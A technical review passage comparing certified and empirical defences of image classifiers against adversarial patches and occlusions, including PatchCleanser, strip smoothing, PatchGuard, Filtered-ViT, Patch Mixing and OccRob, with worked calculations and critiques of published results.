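In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) distinguish empirical defences of this sort, which later attacks often get around, from certified defences, which come with a proof that must hold wherever the attacker puts the patch. A certified defence therefore can't depend on knowing the weak places. Jacob and colleagues divide the certified defences for ordinary classifiers into two groups. One limits how much of the image each part of the computation can see, so a patch can corrupt only a few parts. The other covers the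 image with masks, at least one of which must hide the whole patch.

### Two rounds of masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) developed PatchCleanser, a masking defence that works with any classifier. It assumes one square patch of a known maximum size, anywhere in the image and with any content. A plain grey square of that size fits this description, so its guarantee also covers compact occlusions.

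The program first prepares a set of masks such that any possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. *PatchCURE*, a later defence built on the same algorithm, gives the rule for their size. If neighbouring masks are $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, *PatchCURE* (2023) requires a mask width of at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

For a patch 32 pixels wide, or 2% of the image, six mask positions along each axis require masks 64 pixels wide, spaced 33 pixels apart. This gives 36 masks, each covering 8.2% of the image.

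In the first round, the program makes 36 copies of the image, applies a different mask to each and classifies them all. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they don't, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and classifies it again with each mask in the set added as a second mask. If all of these answers match the copy's first-round answer, the program returns that answer. Otherwise it discards the copy. If it discards every minority copy, it returns the majority answer.

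The second round is needed because an attacker can influence every copy in which the patch is still visible. At least one copy has no visible patch, but the first round doesn't identify which one.

The proof needs a condition on the original image, before any attack. The classifier $F$ must give the right answer $y$ under every pair of masks from the set $\mathcal{M}$:

$$F(x \oplus m \oplus m') = y \qquad \text{for all } m, m' \in \mathcal{M}$$

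The 36 masks form 630 distinct pairs. The condition also includes each mask paired with itself, which is the same as using one mask. This adds 36 copies, so there are 666 to check.

Suppose an image meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch. Let $m^*$ be a mask that hides the patch completely. The attacked image and the original are identical once both are masked with $m^*$, so the classifier gives the right answer for that mask. If all the first-round answers agree, they must therefore all be right.

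If the first-round answers disagree, the program can't return a wrong minority answer. One of the second masks it tries on a copy with a wrong answer is $m^*$, which hides the patch and restores the right answer, so the second-round answers don't all match the wrong one. If the majority is right, the program therefore discards every minority copy and returns the majority answer. If the majority is wrong, the copy with $m^*$ is in the minority, and all of its second-round answers are right because each comes from the original image under two masks, so the program returns the right answer.

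The best version of PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% for a 2% patch. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out, because an image that fails the condition may still be classified correctly with every patch an attacker tries.

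Checking the condition amounts to an exhaustive search, over a coarse grid, for a plain occlusion that causes an error. Only about 26% of the images that PatchCleanser classified correctly (21.8/83.9) had a pair of masks that caused an error, even though two masks can cover up to 16% of the image. Gupta and colleagues' strokes covered a nominal 2% of the image and succeeded on more than 95% of images. The models differ, and PatchCleanser's had extra training on images with squares blanked out, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the strokes' near-total success depends on their being thin, coloured and scattered. Classifiers may be far less susceptible to one or two plain squares.

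### Voting over strips

Smoothing over image strips, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, shows the classifier one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time and blanks out the rest. It does this for every horizontal position and returns the class predicted most often. A patch can affect only the predictions for strips that it touches.

For a patch $p$ pixels wide and strips $b$ pixels wide, that is $p + b - 1$ strips. In the worst case, the patch turns every one of those votes from the right class to its closest rival, and each change reduces the lead by two. The answer is therefore certain to survive if

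$$n_y - \max_{c \neq y} n_c > 2\,(p + b - 1)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$. With a 32-pixel patch and strips 19 pixels wide, for example, the patch touches 50 of the 224 strips, so the right class needs a lead of more than 100 votes.

Classifying an image from a 19-pixel strip requires much more tolerance to occlusion than PatchCleanser does, because the strip shows about 8% of the image, whereas PatchCleanser's classifier always receives at least 84%. Naseer and colleagues removed squares at random and found that transformers such as DeiT tolerate occlusion far better than ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues therefore used vision transformers in Smoothed-ViT, their 2022 defence based on this kind of smoothing. A transformer can also save time by leaving out the tokens of the blank squares. In ViT-B/16, a 19-pixel strip touches two or three of the 14 columns of tokens,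 so only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens remain.

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, compared Smoothed-ViT with a ResNet-50 that used the same kind of smoothing. With one 2% patch, the transformer's robust accuracy was 40.1% and the ResNet-50's was 28.6%. They counted a prediction as robust only if the right class led by the margin in the formula above. This measure resembles certified accuracy, but they applied it to images with actual patches.

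The two defences protect against a search by combining the answers from many occluded copies. This relies on tolerance to random occlusion, which doesn't stop a search on its own. The difference between the families therefore matters more for defended classifiers than Gupta and colleagues' results for undefended ones suggest. *MRCert* (October 2026) presents a defence that uses ViT as its base model, and describes ViT as the best-performing choice in many certified defences.

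### Later certified results

In 2025, Jacob and colleagues still called PatchCleanser the state of the art. Its main drawback is that it has to run the classifier many times, and the number of runs can grow with the square of the number of masks. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead use one round of masking, with masks arranged so that exactly $k$ of them hide any given patch. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's across three datasets, including ImageNet.

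The theorems in their main text establish how many masks hide the patch, but that doesn't by itself guarantee that the program returns the right class. When the answers disagree, the program returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times or, if there is none, the majority class. Suppose $k$ is 4, there are 36 masks, and the right class is "dog". The four copies that hide the patch give "dog", and if the other 32 all give "cat", the program correctly returns "dog". But if one of those 32 also gives "dog", the right class appears five times and the program returns "cat". An attacker might also produce exactly four votes for a third class.

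Other methods offer a weaker guarantee called certified detection, which means that any patch that changes the answer for a certified image will trigger a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) introduces one such method, HiCert. Against a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, HiCert reached a certified accuracy of 70.1% with a ViT and 73.6% with a ResNet. Three earlier methods reached 64.9% with the ViT and 55.9% with the ResNet, because they can certify an image only if its masked copies all get the same label. These rates aren't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because PatchCleanser guarantees the right answer for certified images. HiCert's confidence threshold balances the number of certified images against false alarms.

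The ViT and ResNet labels are probably reversed in one set of these figures, so the results can't show which architecture is easier to certify. HiCert certified 72.7% of all images with the ViT, including 16.8 percentage points from images whose masked copies got different labels. Subtracting those leaves 55.9%, exactly the earlier methods' figure for the ResNet. The same subtraction for the ResNet, 74.7 − 9.8, gives 64.9%, the earlier methods' figure for the ViT.

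All these percentages are for labelled test images. PatchCleanser's check needs the true label, so it can't certify a new, unlabelled photograph. *MRCert* aims to remove this restriction by certifying images that reach a deployed system with a patch already on them.

### Scattered strokes

A proof of robustness to one compact patch doesn't cover the same area spread over many strokes. PatchCleanser is hard to extend to several patches because the masks become too numerous and hide too much of the image in combination. To protect against two patches, the first round would have to try every pair of masks, and the proof's condition would have to hold for every set of four. The same 36 masks would give 58,905 such sets, and a single set could hide up to a third of the image.

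Covering twenty-one strokes would take twenty-one masks in the first round. Each stroke is 24 by 2 pixels and fits in a square of about 25 by 25. With ten mask positions along each axis, the masks would have to be 44 pixels wide, and twenty-one of them could cover four fifths of the image. There would also be about $2 \times 10^{21}$ ways to place them.

Smoothing over strips fails for a similar reason. A 32-pixel square touches 50 of the 224 strips, or 22%. Twenty-one strokes at random positions and angles cover the same area but touch about 97% of the strips. The attacker could in principle change almost every vote, so no lead in votes is large enough for a proof. The defence might still work well in practice, since a strip with only a few altered pixels may get the right label anyway.

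Gupta and colleagues tested neither of these defences, but they attacked a network protected by PatchGuard and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The last column again excludes failed searches.

| Model | Success rate | Average queries | Average queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 | 646 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, limit on overall length | 100% | 381 | 381 |
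| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, limit of 4/255 | 100% | 243 | 243 |
| BagNet-17 with PatchGuard | 55.2% | 4,817 | 610 |

Adversarial training against faint perturbations made the strokes more effective. The search took less than half as long on the model trained with the 4/255 limit as on the standard ResNet-50. One likely reason is that adversarially trained models tend to be less confident about ordinary images, so a smaller change in the scores is enough to change the prediction.

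PatchGuard, one of the defences that limit how much of the image each part of the computation uses, did much better. In BagNet-17, each final feature depends on a square of only 17 by 17 pixels, and PatchGuard masks features that give suspiciously strong evidence for a class. If neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect about 36 of the roughly 680 features, while twenty-one scattered strokes with the same total area affect around 200. However, each stroke adds less false evidence in any one place than the patch does.

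The successful searches against PatchGuard took about 610 queries on average, no more than on an undefended ResNet-50, while the other 44.8% still hadn't succeeded after 10,000. For most images, the attack therefore either succeeded quickly or didn't succeed within the limit, and more queries would probably help the attacker little. Gupta and colleagues didn't attack BagNet-17 without PatchGuard or report PatchGuard's settings, so it is unclear how much of this protection comes from PatchGuard.

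The protection also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. According to Xiang and colleagues, the best earlier defences with such small fields of view classified only about 55% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. If BagNet-17 with PatchGuard matched that accuracy, it would still classify about 25% of all images correctly after the attack, compared with about 1% for a standard ResNet-50.

### Several patches at once

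Khanal and colleagues designed Filtered-ViT for images with more than one patch. It adds a filter in front of Smoothed-ViT. For each pixel, the filter computes a median colour in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, giving more weight to neighbours that are nearby, similar in colour or important to the model. It then blends the three results, favouring the window whose colours vary least.

The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet with up to four patches, which Khanal and colleagues placed in the corners of the image.

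| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ResNet-50 with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the image | 53.2% | 43.8% | 30.2% |
| Two, 1% each | 51.9% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% | 18.3% |
| One, 4% of the image | 36.7% | 35.3% | 20.1% |

Filtered-ViT's lead over Smoothed-ViT is largest with four small patches and nearly disappears with one patch of the same total area. The size of the filter's windows may explain this. A 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide and a 4% patch about 45, so a larger share of the 4% patch is too far from its edge for a 7-pixel window to reach the original image. There the filter can blur the patch's texture but can't replace it with the surroundings.

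These results come from tests with particular patches, and Khanal and colleagues give no proof for several patches at once. Placing the patches in the corners also makes defence easier if the smoothing uses vertical strips, because a patch in the top left corner and one in the bottom left touch the same strips. With 19-pixel strips, four patches in separate columns would touch about 160 of the 224 strips, while four in the corners would touch at most about 80. Khanal and colleagues also don't name the model on which they optimised the patches. If it was an undefended model, the test measures transfer and gives little evidence about an attacker who targets Filtered-ViT itself.

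Smoothed-ViT's reported accuracy on unaltered images falls from 77.8% in the tests with one 1% patch to 63.3% in those with four. Unaltered images contain no patches, so either the models or their settings must have changed between tests, which makes the rows of the table harder to compare.

The filter might suit thin strokes better than patches. A stroke 2 pixels wide fills only about 14 of the 49 pixels in a 7-pixel window, so an ordinary median filter would replace it with the background. But Filtered-ViT gives extra weight to neighbours of similar colour, which could preserve the stroke. Testing it with searched strokes would show whether it removes them.

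### Training on occluded images

A defender can also train the classifier on the kind of damage it is likely to encounter. Adversarial training can use harmful occlusions instead of faint perturbations. In 2020, Wu and colleagues proposed training on rectangles placed where they do the most harm. Finding the worst position for every image at every training step takes a lot of computation, so most training recipes use random occlusions. This lowers the average harm but gives no particular protection against the worst case. DeiT's standard recipe includes random occlusions, yet the search still found occlusions that made DeiT-B misclassify nearly every image.

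In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) tried to give convolutional networks the occlusion tolerance of transformers through training alone. Patch Mixing divides a training image into a 7 by 7 grid and replaces some of the squares with squares from another image. The label mixes the two classes in the same proportions. Lee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and Swin from scratch with the usual recipe, but replaced Random Erasing with Patch Mixing because using both destroyed too much of the image.

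The first test used images altered in the same way as the Patch Mixing training images. The original ConvNeXt lost far more accuracy than the original Swin as the number of squares from other images rose, but a ConvNeXt trained with Patch Mixing did about as well as the original Swin. Two further test sets used occluders that weren't part of the training. One has cut-out objects such as drones and skateboards pasted over 10% to 30% of each ImageNet validation image. The other has photographs of real objects behind wooden blocks or cardboard, and an answer is correct if the true class is among the top five.

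| Model | Pasted objects | Pasted objects, with Patch Mixing | Real occluders | Real occluders, with Patch Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.6% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49.4% | 50.1% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Swin-T | 56.5% | 57.2% | 41.9% | 40.2% |
| Swin-S | 60.4% | 60.2% | 44.3% | 48.2% |

With pasted objects as occluders, Patch Mixing closed only 1.3 points of the 8.9-point gap between ConvNeXt-T and the original Swin-T, and 0.7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger models. Most of what ConvNeXt learned seems to apply only to square patches on a grid. Swin's advantage over ConvNeXt therefore probably doesn't come only from the occlusions seen in training.

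The results with real occluders are less certain. That set has just over 40 objects with 13 photographs of each, so differences of two points could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that Patch Mixing helps convolutional networks but not transformers, yet Swin-S, a transformer, gained the most in this test.

They did not test occlusions found by search. Training of this kind may be more useful as preparation for a certified defence, because PatchCleanser needs a classifier that stays correct under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues gave their classifiers extra training for this purpose, using Cutout, which blanks out squares of the image.

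### Exact verification of small networks

The certified defences change how a classifier reaches its answer, whereas formal verification leaves the classifier as it is and involves trying to prove that no permitted occlusion changes its answer on a given image. Guo and colleagues' verification tool, OccRob, either produces a proof or finds an occlusion that causes an error, unless it runs out of time.

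OccRob represents the occlusion as a small neural network placed in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the occlusion's position, size and colour as inputs, and its first layers compute the occluded image from them. For example, if an image has four pixels with values 0.4, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.72, a black one-pixel occlusion over the second pixel gives 0.4, 0, 0.55 and 0.72. If the occlusion lies halfway between the second and fourth pixels, each loses half its value, giving 0.4, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.36. Existing verification software can then check whether any input in the permitted range changes the predicted class. To save time, OccRob divides the range of positions into smaller parts and tries the most likely wrong classes first.

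Guo and colleagues tested OccRob on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Their networks had between 70 and 1,300 ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. On a digit classifier with 600 ReLUs, they checked 30 images, allowing each value in a region of 5 by 5 pixels to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. OccRob proved 8 images safe, taking nearly six minutes each on average, and found errors on the other 22. With a 2 by 2 region and changes of at most 0.05, it proved 28 safe in about two minutes each. These tests allow only limited changes within a small region, so they are closer to faint local perturbations than to occlusion. Guo and colleagues also verified single-colour occlusions of up to 10 by 10 pixels, with average times of up to about five minutes.

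ImageNet classifiers are far beyond this range. The first layer of ResNet-50 alone has about 800,000 ReLUs, more than 600 times as many as the largest network in these tests. OccRob also handles only fully connected networks with ReLUs, which excludes transformers.

The simplest occlusions, however, can be checked without verification software. A 32-pixel square of one fixed colour has 37,249 whole-pixel positions on a 224-pixel image, and a computer can run any ImageNet classifier on all of them. If the answer never changes, this proves that the classifier withstands a square of that size and colour at every such position on that image. Otherwise, the same runs give a complete map of the positions where the square changes the answer. Adding a second such square raises the number of combinations to about 694 million per image.
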